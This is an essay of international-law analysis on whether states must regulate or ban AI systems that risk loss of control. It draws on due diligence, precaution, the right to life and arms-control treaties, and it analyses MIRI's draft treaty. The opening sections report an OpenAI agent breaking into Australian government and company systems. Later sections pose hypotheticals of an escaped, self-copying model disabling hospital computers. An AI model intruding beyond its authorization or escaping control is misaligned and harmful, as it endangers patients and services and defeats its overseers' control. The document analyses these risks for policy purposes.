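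Due diligence includes what a government does to learn about risks. The US government could hardly have known in June about a breach that the company itself had missed, but it could have required companies to assess such tests beforehand, monitor them as they ran, and report intrusions quickly. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it, Australia could have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

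It is doubtful whether the harm was significant. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government had to pay for an investigation, but if that cost were enough to make the harm significant, almost any intrusion would qualify.

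Australia would have a better argument if it relied on the risk of the whole activity. Information Age reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. These intrusions suggest that a similar agent might one day interfere with a hospital or a power company, although many minor intrusions do not establish a high probability of significant harm. The argument would then depend on whether an informed observer could have foreseen this risk in June. The risk became much harder to deny after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

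Australia's announced responses were mainly domestic. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A taskforce was to examine whether anyone had committed a crime, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported, and the government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. Australia would have needed American consent to bring a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, because Washington withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

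### Whether the duty covers software

The 2001 articles may exclude the Medicare incident for the simpler reason that it had no physical consequences. The Commission wanted the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity, not from an intervening policy decision. Its example was a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that a government will use them in a war.

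Under this test, the articles could reasonably be read to cover an escaped model that shut down a power grid. The damage would be physical, and no government would have decided to cause it, so the escape resembles the accidental explosion. It is less clear that running software is an activity with a physical quality of its own. The weapons-help case is harder to bring within the articles because a private group has to decide to build and use the weapon. That decision breaks the direct physical link the Commission had in mind, even though it is not a policy decision.

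An advocate can answer that the Commission adopted this limit to keep its project manageable, mainly by excluding harm from monetary and social policies. Custom need not have the same limit. Sulyok cites Corfu Channel, which did not concern the environment, to show that the underlying principle extends further. In *Duties Owed* (2017), Beatrice Walton argued that states should be liable for the transboundary harm of minor cyber attacks they sponsor, such as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and which the United States attributed to North Korea. She argued that this harm can include intangible economic damage. But she was writing about deliberate attacks by states, and she proposed this liability to fill what she saw as a gap in the law.

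The duty stated in Corfu Channel is limited to what a government knowingly allows, and it does not include the Commission's requirements for authorisation and assessment. An advocate who wants those requirements has to explain why rules written for factories and dams should apply to software.

States also disagree about whether they have a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving computers, but it presented this as a voluntary norm. The Netherlands, France, Germany and Japan have treated due diligence as an obligation, and the Dutch government has said that the harm need not be physical. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that such a rule exists specifically for cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice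 and legal conviction needed to establish a general obligation of due diligence.

The legal scholars Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued in 2021 that this debate starts from the wrong question, because states already have several protective duties, including the one in Corfu Channel and the no-harm rule, that apply to computers as they do to any other technology. This is persuasive in principle, since nobody required a separate customary rule for pulp mills. But what governments say about a rule is also evidence of how far it extends, and the United States, which has authority over OpenAI and several of its main competitors, rejects the obligation.

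Even Australia's position would not clearly help it in the Medicare case. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows about the act and can end it. OpenAI is a private company, so its agent's intrusion was probably not an internationally wrongful act, and the intrusion had ended before anyone knew about it.

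### When effort can only mean abstaining

Even if states agreed that the duty covers AI, it would still be a duty of effort, which normally permits the activity. Pemmaraju recounts that the Commission's first special rapporteur on the subject wanted to regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition". Under the articles, states consulting on precautions should consider the activity's social and economic advantages, which a red line disregards, and whether the cost of prevention would make the activity unviable.

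A duty of effort also leaves victims without compensation if an accident happens despite a government's care. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks to other fields, including nuclear power, for models such as shared compensation funds and strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault. These would help people after an accident, but they would not forbid anyone to take the risk.

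Sometimes, though, the only precaution that works is to not carry out the activity. The closest parallel in the legal literature is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles that aircraft spray into the stratosphere. The particles could alter rainfall and disrupt the monsoon in countries that never agreed to the project. Stopping suddenly could also be disastrous, because temperatures would rise rapidly.

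Sulyok sets out three ways to interpret the duty of prevention. Under the strictest, states may not deploy the technology unless they can rule out transboundary harm with certainty. A more moderate interpretation allows deployment with safeguards such as transparency and impact assessments. The most permissive only requires a government to limit side effects and deal with the harm they cause. Sulyok rejects this last interpretation because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. She finds strong arguments that deployment would be unlawful.

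One of these arguments comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment on the Bosnian genocide, in which the court said that a state cannot have fulfilled a duty to prevent something if it actively participated in it. The argument works well against a government that sprays the particles itself, but less well against one that only fails to stop a private AI company. It would apply more directly if the government ran or commissioned the AI project.

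The two technologies also cause harm differently. Spraying may change the weather abroad even when everything goes as planned, and no safeguard can keep the effects inside one country. A model's escape is an accident that containment might prevent. Whether a government must forbid a model therefore depends on whether the available safeguards work. If developers can reliably contain and shut down a certain kind of system, due diligence requires the government to make them do so. If they cannot, a licence with conditions nobody can meet does not prevent harm, and refusing the licence may be the only appropriate measure.

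The articles give this argument some support. The required care increases with the danger, a government may refuse authorisation, and it bears more of the burden of proving that it met its duty than the complaining countries do. But a state that cannot prevent harm entirely need only minimise the risk. Governments license nuclear power stations, which carry a small risk of disaster, and the Commission expected governments to regulate such activities strictly rather than abandon them. The strictest interpretation would also seem to make nuclear weapons unlawful, yet in a single 1996 opinion the International Court of Justice affirmed the duty to protect other states' environments and found no comprehensive ban on those weapons.

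A small chance of a million deaths is not enough to turn the duty to prevent harm into a prohibition. An advocate of a ban would also have to show that no safeguard could reduce the risk to a level that other states can reasonably be expected to accept. That argument is plausible for a model that can copy itself and that its developers cannot reliably contain, though no court has accepted it for any technology. The resulting ban would last only until somebody developed adequate safeguards.

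## The right to life and the precautionary principle

Governments owe each other the duty to prevent cross-border harm, but they do not owe it to the people an AI system might kill, and they disagree about whether it covers software. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue instead from human rights that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about whether that danger is real, so the paper relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.

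The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It applies beyond the environment, including to dangerous technologies.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
4. Precaution lowers the certainty required before that duty arises, at least for grave threats to many people.
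5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Human rights bodies have firmly established that the right to life covers threats from private actors. The premises about precaution have much less legal authority, though an advocate may not need all of them.

### Whether precaution is general law

States adopted the best-known version of the principle in the Rio Declaration at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, a state may not cite scientific doubt to justify "postponing cost-effective measures" when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is not binding. Treaties on climate change, biodiversity and marine pollution contain similar provisions, but those bind only their parties.

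International courts have avoided saying that precaution binds all states. In the Hormones case of 1998, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European side argued that precaution was a general rule of international law. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body left the question open, saying that precaution "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. It also held that precaution could not override the risk assessment required by the WTO's food safety agreement, and the Europeans lost. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops found that the legal debate was still going on.

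The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2011, in an advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It saw "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", but did not say the approach was already custom. The Chamber's holding on due diligence is more useful to advocates. It requires a sponsoring state to act when the evidence about an activity is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This test is workable and concerns a government's control over private contractors. However, the Chamber had a firmer legal basis than an AI advocate would have, because binding mining regulations already required precaution.

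Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle without making fully clear what kind of law they mean. If they mean a principle common to national legal systems, they would need to survey those systems, but they mention only examples such as the United States and the European Union. If they mean custom, the 1998 and 2011 rulings suggest that it is still forming. They do cite a leading textbook in which Philippe Sands and others find enough state practice for a strong argument that precaution has become custom.

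Extending the precautionary principle to AI is a further step. States have written precaution into agreements on chemicals, genetically modified organisms and food safety, and European Union courts apply it to medicines. These examples show that precaution has spread to public health, but they all concern physical products, and the food safety agreement permits provisional measures without requiring them. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the principle's purpose supports extending it to AI, because the Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns. This is a good reason to extend precaution to AI, but it does not show that states have done so. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom they cite as a dissenting view, concluded in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment under general international law.

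### What precaution would require

Even if the precautionary principle applied to AI, it might not oblige a government to do anything. Under the Rio Declaration's wording, a government cannot refuse to regulate because scientists disagree, but it can still refuse because regulation would cost too much.

On a weaker reading, precaution only justifies regulation a state has chosen. The Appellate Body accepted in Hormones that governments may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. This could protect a country that banned an AI product and then faced a trade complaint, but it would not help anyone force a reluctant country to act.

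The most demanding reading of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to carry out a hazardous activity must first show that it is safe. Judge Christopher Weeramantry defended such a reversal in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests, arguing that the party creating a danger often has most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI developers. Reversing the burden would give a legal basis to the Beijing scientists' demand that developers show their systems will not cross red lines. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills.

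### Duties to protect life

The right to life has a much firmer legal basis than the precautionary principle. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, forbids states from taking life arbitrarily and requires them to protect it by law. European, American and African human rights treaties contain similar guarantees.

The ban on arbitrary killing applies directly to AI that a government builds itself. Druzin and colleagues argue that no legitimate aim could be proportionate to human extinction. That is true of extinction as an outcome, but governments often accept a small risk of an outcome they would never accept as a certainty, as when they build dams above towns. If a company builds the AI, the argument must rely on the state's duty to protect life, because human rights treaties do not bind companies directly.

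The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of 18 independent experts that monitors the covenant, gave the most detailed account of that duty in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. States must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private persons and companies, and a state can violate the covenant even if nobody dies. States need only take reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on them. The Committee also wanted governments to make contingency plans for disasters, such as massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. General comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight.

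The Committee came closest to addressing AI in a paragraph on autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". In its view, states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This condition puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it is not a ban. The Committee also accepts that killing in accordance with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary, so in the munition case an army that could show it had followed the rules on attacks would probably meet the condition. For an AI system that is not a weapon, the paragraph is at best an analogy, but it is useful because it shows that the Committee was willing to ask for proof in advance.

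The UN Human Rights Committee also expects states to do everything necessary to prevent weapons of mass destruction from spreading, which includes keeping them out of the hands of private groups. A government that knowingly let a company release the model in the weapons-help case would find it hard to claim that it had taken all necessary measures. But the Committee tied these measures to states' existing international obligations, so what states must do depends largely on the weapons treaties.

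The European Court of Human Rights has been more specific about what protecting life requires. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In 2004 the Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and did not take appropriate preventive measures, according to PastPaperHero's student summary, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*. The Court requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private. In a later Portuguese hospital case, it held that the duty to regulate includes supervision and enforcement, according to a passage that Lexploria reproduces. An AI safety law that nobody enforced would therefore not be enough.

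### Whether extinction is a foreseeable threat

Turkish officials had a report about a specific danger at a specific site. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction. An opponent can argue that the threat is too speculative to be foreseeable, and that it fails the European Court's usual test of a "real and immediate risk" to life.

Druzin and colleagues reply that human rights bodies have moved away from requiring that threats be imminent. Their best authority is a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights told states to follow the precautionary principle to protect the right to life from possible serious and irreversible environmental damage. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee also told states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach. But both statements concern the environment, and the Committee did not repeat the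 reference to precaution in its paragraphs on cyberattacks or threats from private actors.

Two other cases are less helpful than they look. In Tătar v. Romania (2009), about a gold mine that used cyanide, the European Court relied on precaution but found a violation of the right to private and family life, not the right to life. In Billy v. Australia (2022), Druzin and colleagues report, the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising sea levels would pose to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years. The Committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

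Druzin and colleagues generalise from these cases using the rule that courts should interpret human rights so that they are effective. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, said that waiting until the last minute would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". This applies especially to a system that can copy itself, since a government may have no later chance to intervene. But it only explains why a state should act early against a threat, and a court would still have to decide which disputed threats count.

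The European Court's 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland gives a more precise standard. Four older women and an association of senior women, the KlimaSeniorinnen, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The commentary *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* quotes the Court's requirement that a threat to life be "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable" and have some closeness in substance and time to the harm complained of. The commentary describes this as a significant move towards a standard of reasonable risk. The difficult word for AI is "ascertainable". In the climate case, the judges could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that Switzerland had accepted. They found violations of the rights to private and family life and to a fair trial, but not of the right to life.

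Courts have already faced a claim that a new technology might destroy the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, critics claimed that it could create black holes that would swallow the Earth, and they asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the project. The Court refused to issue an emergency order. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It reasoned that a complainant must give a coherent account of how the harm might happen, even when the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth.

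Advocates of AI regulation are in a better position than the collider's critics were, because many researchers in the field share their concern. In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, over a third agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That would arguably amount to "plausible indications" of risk under the Seabed Chamber's test. It is weaker evidence of an ascertainable threat, because respondents could find such a catastrophe plausible and still think it very unlikely.

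An advocate could avoid much of this difficulty by making a narrower claim. The right to life protects one hospital patient as much as it protects humanity, and a government can hardly call a lethal cyberattack by an AI agent unforeseeable after such agents have broken into companies and government websites. This argument hardly needs the precautionary principle, because the Committee's test of a reasonably foreseeable threat does not require scientific agreement. The resulting duty would cover the safeguards most likely to prevent an escape, though perhaps not measures justified only by the risk of extinction.

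### People in other countries and the case against the United States

The United States has jurisdiction over several of the leading AI companies, and it ratified the covenant in 1992. In a 2023 essay, an advocate argued that the country may be in breach of the covenant. That year the White House had updated its strategic plan for AI research, which listed among the long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The advocate inferred that the government knew of the threat and could have responded with ordinary measures such as licensing and supervision. The advocate dated the obligation to the release of ChatGPT, arguing that the danger then became real enough to ordinary people, officials and experts.

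One sentence in a research plan is weak evidence that a government foresaw deaths. The date is also hard to defend, because a chatbot's popularity shows little about the danger of later systems. But the essay's general approach is sound. What a state knew still counts after a change of president, and the incidents of 2026 are much better evidence than the plan.

The more serious obstacle is that most people an escaped model could harm live outside the United States. Article 2 of the covenant obliges a state to ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as covering only people who meet both conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee reads it more broadly, and says that states must regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad.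 This arguably expands the usual test of jurisdiction, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018). The United States objected to the Committee's views on people abroad and on private conduct before the Committee adopted them.

The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion supports the broader interpretation for environmental damage, and Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle "clearly" covers AI. The European Court has been more restrictive. On the same day as its judgment against Switzerland, it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions, reasoning that a duty to everyone whom a country's emissions might affect would have no practical limit. An AI model available worldwide raises the same concern.

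The American objection does not defeat the whole case, because an escaped model would also endanger Americans, whom the covenant plainly protects. Measures that kept a model from escaping would protect everyone else as well. China, where many of the other leading AI companies are based, has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so an advocate would have to rely there on the right to life as customary international law.

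### The benefits of AI

Another objection is that regulation can itself cause deaths. John McGinnis, an American legal scholar, argues that AI brings certain and substantial benefits while experts do not agree that it threatens humanity, so governments should wait to regulate it until they know more. Druzin and colleagues compare this to the 1991 climate negotiations, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of waiting for conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

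That answers the case for waiting, but not the point that delay can also postpone benefits. If delaying a model for a year also delayed a medical treatment, 2,000 people might die as a result. Suppose the year would also give developers time to remove a risk that the model would kill a million people, and informed estimates of that risk range from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. The delay would then prevent between 10 and 100,000 deaths on average, depending on the estimate. It would prevent more deaths than it caused if the risk were above 0.2 per cent, but the estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

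The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is known for criticising strong versions of precaution as paralysing, because they forbid both action and inaction. But Druzin and colleagues point out that he makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, where he recommends a large margin of safety, achieved in the least costly way. His approach would favour the delay in the example.

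The precautionary principle gives less guidance if AI might also prevent a catastrophe, for instance by speeding up vaccine development during a pandemic. Restricting AI to guard against one disaster would then reduce protection against the other. The right to life does not settle the matter either, since it also obliges governments to protect people from disease, and UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI for that purpose. The objection is therefore strongest against a general halt to AI development and much weaker against rules on containment and shutdown, which leave most medical uses alone.

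### Regulation without a ban

Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments have a duty to regulate AI, but they deliberately leave the form of regulation open. Human rights courts usually let governments choose how to meet their obligations. As with the duty to prevent cross-border harm, a government could comply by licensing and supervising AI companies, and would have to ban a system only if no lesser measure protected people effectively.

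Druzin and colleagues come close to that condition when they write that if developers cannot design AI to respect the right to life, states must reconsider whether such programmes are compatible with that right. They also cite the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires its parties to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses, though a government could carry out that assessment honestly and decide against both.

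### Who could bring a claim over an escaped model

Suppose an American company loses control of a model, copies of it shut down computers at a German hospital, and several patients die. Their relatives could complain about the United States, where the company trained the model, or about Germany, which may have failed to protect its hospitals.

| Claim | Who could bring it | What it could achieve |
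|---|---|---|
| Against the United States, before the Human Rights Committee | Another state that has accepted the procedure | Mediation and a short statement of the facts |
| Against the United States, before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Victims or groups acting for them | Recommendations |
| Against Germany, before the European Court of Human Rights | The relatives, after trying the German courts | A binding judgment and compensation |
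| Against Germany, before the Human Rights Committee | The relatives, after trying the German courts | Non-binding findings that can call for compensation and prevention |

The claims against the United States are weak. It has not accepted individual complaints to the Committee, and it declared on ratification that American courts could not apply the covenant's guarantees directly. It has accepted complaints from other states, as the 2023 essay points out, but if mediation fails, the Committee can only report the facts, not decide whether the covenant was breached. The Inter-American Commission can examine the American record under a 1948 declaration on human rights, but in 2006 it declined to take up an Inuit petition over American greenhouse gas emissions. The essay's main hope is that international embarrassment would influence domestic politics, though it acknowledges that Americans might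 resent foreign interference.

A claim against Germany is more promising because nobody disputes that Germany must protect people in German hospitals. The relatives would have to show that the authorities knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures, such as preparing hospitals for cyberattacks or shutting down copies of the model they had found on German servers. If the relatives won, Germany would owe compensation and a proper investigation. A win might improve emergency planning, but it would not restrain the company that lost control of the model.

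A campaigner would prefer to bring a claim before an AI system escapes. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state can violate the right to life without a death, so the covenant could in principle cover idle copies, or even a laboratory with poor security. The difficulty is finding someone who qualifies as a victim. In 1996 the Committee rejected a complaint about French nuclear tests in the Pacific because the two complainants had not shown a real threat to their own lives. The European Court set a similarly high threshold in the Swiss climate case. According to the British Institute of Human Rights' *Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland's Story*, the four women had to show a "pressing need to ensure their individual protection", and they failed. A threat of extinction fits this test badly because it exposes everyone equally.

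In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of the association but not the individual women. The Court set separate conditions for associations bringing climate cases, but maintained that nobody may sue simply on behalf of the public. An AI safety group in a European country with a major AI laboratory could ask the Court to extend those conditions to AI. If the Court agreed and the group won, the remedy would probably resemble the Swiss one. The Court let Switzerland choose its own measures, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. A government that lost an AI case could therefore introduce a licensing system and let the laboratory stay open.

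## Bans that states create by treaty or Security Council decision

An advocate could leave all these bodies of law aside and ask states to agree on a ban. States may prohibit almost anything by treaty, whether or not an older rule gives them a reason. In the Wimbledon case of 1923, Germany argued that its rights as a neutral country limited its treaty duty to keep the Kiel Canal open to foreign ships. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that the right to make binding agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. The main exception is that a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart. A ban on losing control of AI would not conflict with any peremptory norm.

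Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes this approach in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. He cites no existing rule that requires a ban, and legally he does not need to, but earlier bans suggest that older law can still be useful.

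### Humanitarian bans

The rule against superfluous injury protects soldiers rather than civilians. An army may wound or kill enemy fighters to disable them, but it may not use weapons that cause more suffering than that requires. Governments relied on this idea in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets. An ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so one that bursts inside the body adds pain and death for little military gain. Applying the rule means comparing the injuries a weapon normally causes with its military usefulness.

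In the early 1990s, lawyers disagreed on whether the rule already prohibited lasers designed to blind. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) argued that it did, because blindness is permanent, and cited an estimate that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. American military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was lawful. Officials often added that it is better to be blind than dead. Human Rights Watch replied that armies would probably then shoot the people they had blinded. The rule does not clearly settle the dispute. A commander could see an advantage in blinding soldiers so that they never return to fight, but an army can usually win a battle by disabling its enemies temporarily.

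The ICRC consulted experts at four meetings between 1989 and 1991. Doswald-Beck (1996) recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the experts disagreed on whether blinding was already illegal, but that the vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule anyway. A Swedish and Swiss proposal to declare the use of lasers against people illegal had failed in 1986, partly because most states thought such weapons were science fiction.

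By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser for injuring enemy eyes, and the US Army was about to buy one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The United States alone had opposed a new protocol at the last preparatory meeting, but it reversed its position three weeks before the conference. By then, Human Rights Watch had published its research on American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress had written to the defence secretary. He announced support for a ban without conceding that blinding was already illegal. Evidence that the weapons were real seems to have influenced governments more than the argument that existing law already prohibited them.

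The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) was a narrow compromise. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people using the naked eye or ordinary glasses, but not to develop or produce them. It also does not forbid lasers designed only to attack gunsights and binoculars, although Human Rights Watch had warned that those instruments would focus the beam on the user's eye.

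States had not settled what the older rule required, so supporters could still present the ban as an application of it. When the protocol took effect, the ICRC said in *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) that this confirmed the duty of all states to avoid weapons that cause superfluous injury. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) also described the ban as reaffirming that rule.

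Existing law was clearer on anti-personnel mines, and it did not forbid them. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened a protocol on these mines but still allowed armies to use them if they met conditions such as marking minefields or fitting the mines with self-destruct devices. A year later, a group of states agreed on a total ban outside the CCW. They based it on the prohibition of superfluous injury and the principle of distinction, and noted in the preamble that public calls for a ban showed the role of the public conscience.

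These reasons also helped states decide what to ban. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that the mine treaty covers mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, because nobody then controls whom they kill. It does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, similarly exempts weapons with fewer than ten bombs if each bomb is heavy enough, aims at a single target and can self-destruct and self-deactivate. Those weapons are less likely to hit civilians across a wide area or to leave unexploded bombs behind.

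The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closest to a ban that its parties thought existing law already required. They declared that any use of nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law, a conclusion the International Court of Justice had been unable to reach in 1996. But they also banned possession, which humanitarian law does not generally regulate. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States, Britain and France said they never would, and denied that the treaty contributed to customary law.

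### Bans for the sake of security

When states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, no general rule forbade a country to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. In the NPT's preamble, the parties justified the treaty on the practical ground that nuclear war would devastate all mankind. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by all parties to negotiate on disarmament.

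The environmental modification convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1976, is less well known but more relevant to AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States had seeded clouds over South-East Asia to make enemy supply routes impassable. States feared that armies might one day cause earthquakes, tsunamis or changes in climate, most of which were far beyond anyone's ability. They agreed not to make hostile use of such techniques if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. In the preamble they cited the danger of new means of warfare. They also recalled the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment, which includes a version of the no-harm rule, but did not claim that it already prohibited these techniques.

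| Ban | Main reasons | Role of earlier law |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Superfluous injury | Justified the ban; experts disagreed on whether it already forbade blinding |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Superfluous injury, distinction, public conscience | Justified the ban, though another treaty still allowed the mines |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Distinction, lasting harm to civilians | Justified the ban |
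| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Catastrophic harm; any use would violate humanitarian law | Already forbade use, according to the parties; justified the ban on possession |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Danger of nuclear war | Absent |
| Environmental modification, 1976 | Danger of new means of warfare | Absent as a prohibition; mentioned in the preamble |

A red line on loss of control fits better with the last two bans, because its supporters mainly want to prevent a disaster that would threaten every state. The 1976 convention shows that states can restrict a technology before it exists because of what it might do. But it forbids only hostile use, while a company would probably lose control of an AI model by accident. It also prohibits damage only to other parties, so it does not protect states that have not joined.

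### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a loss-of-control ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI's central belief is that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026). The proposal has two main versions. The first is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose writers say they are not well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises that draft and adds a longer defence.

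The draft's stated grounds are almost entirely practical. In the preamble, which is modelled on the NPT's, the parties would say they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". They would cite earlier arms control agreements as precedents, but would not mention any duty to protect life or to prevent harm abroad. The wording is also stronger than the argument for the treaty requires. Scher and colleagues think that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a ban, but a government that put the risk at only 10 per cent might hesitate to sign a preamble that treats extinction as certain.

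Under the first article, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or allow activities that materially advance towards it. The remaining articles make this more concrete:

- Parties must ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
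- Parties must prevent research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train.

Without the restriction on research, a fixed limit on training computation would allow steadily more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. After two years of such progress, an equally capable model would need about 4.4 × 10²³ operations and could qualify for approval.

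The draft treaty bans steps that might lead to loss of control, rather than loss of control itself. In the escaped-model case, the home state would have breached the treaty if it had let the company train the model above the limit. If the model was smaller and the company had approval, the escape itself would not violate the draft, though inspectors might find copies running in monitored facilities.

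The paper uses precedents to show that states can agree on such measures, though it says this does not prove the measures would work. Its precedent for numerical limits is a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and its precedent for short-notice inspections is the CWC. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the NPT and the CWC.

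Some of the precedents are weaker. Scher and colleagues present the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a new technology, but it restricts only use and transfer. They concede that the protocol would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. Their precedents for the restriction on research are mainly American laws, such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and voluntary guidelines that scientists adopted for genetic engineering in 1975. Neither shows that governments would let foreign inspectors interview their researchers.

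A proposal that relies on consent also has to persuade governments that a treaty is the right remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much less fully for its further claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that states must conclude it now. Scher and colleagues add reasons for both claims, including that chips will become harder to track as they spread, but they accept that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

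### What consent alone cannot do

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Researchers at MIRI consider countries staying outside a treaty a much greater problem for AI, because they think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. Their draft treaty would deny AI chips to those countries. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb AI facilities there.

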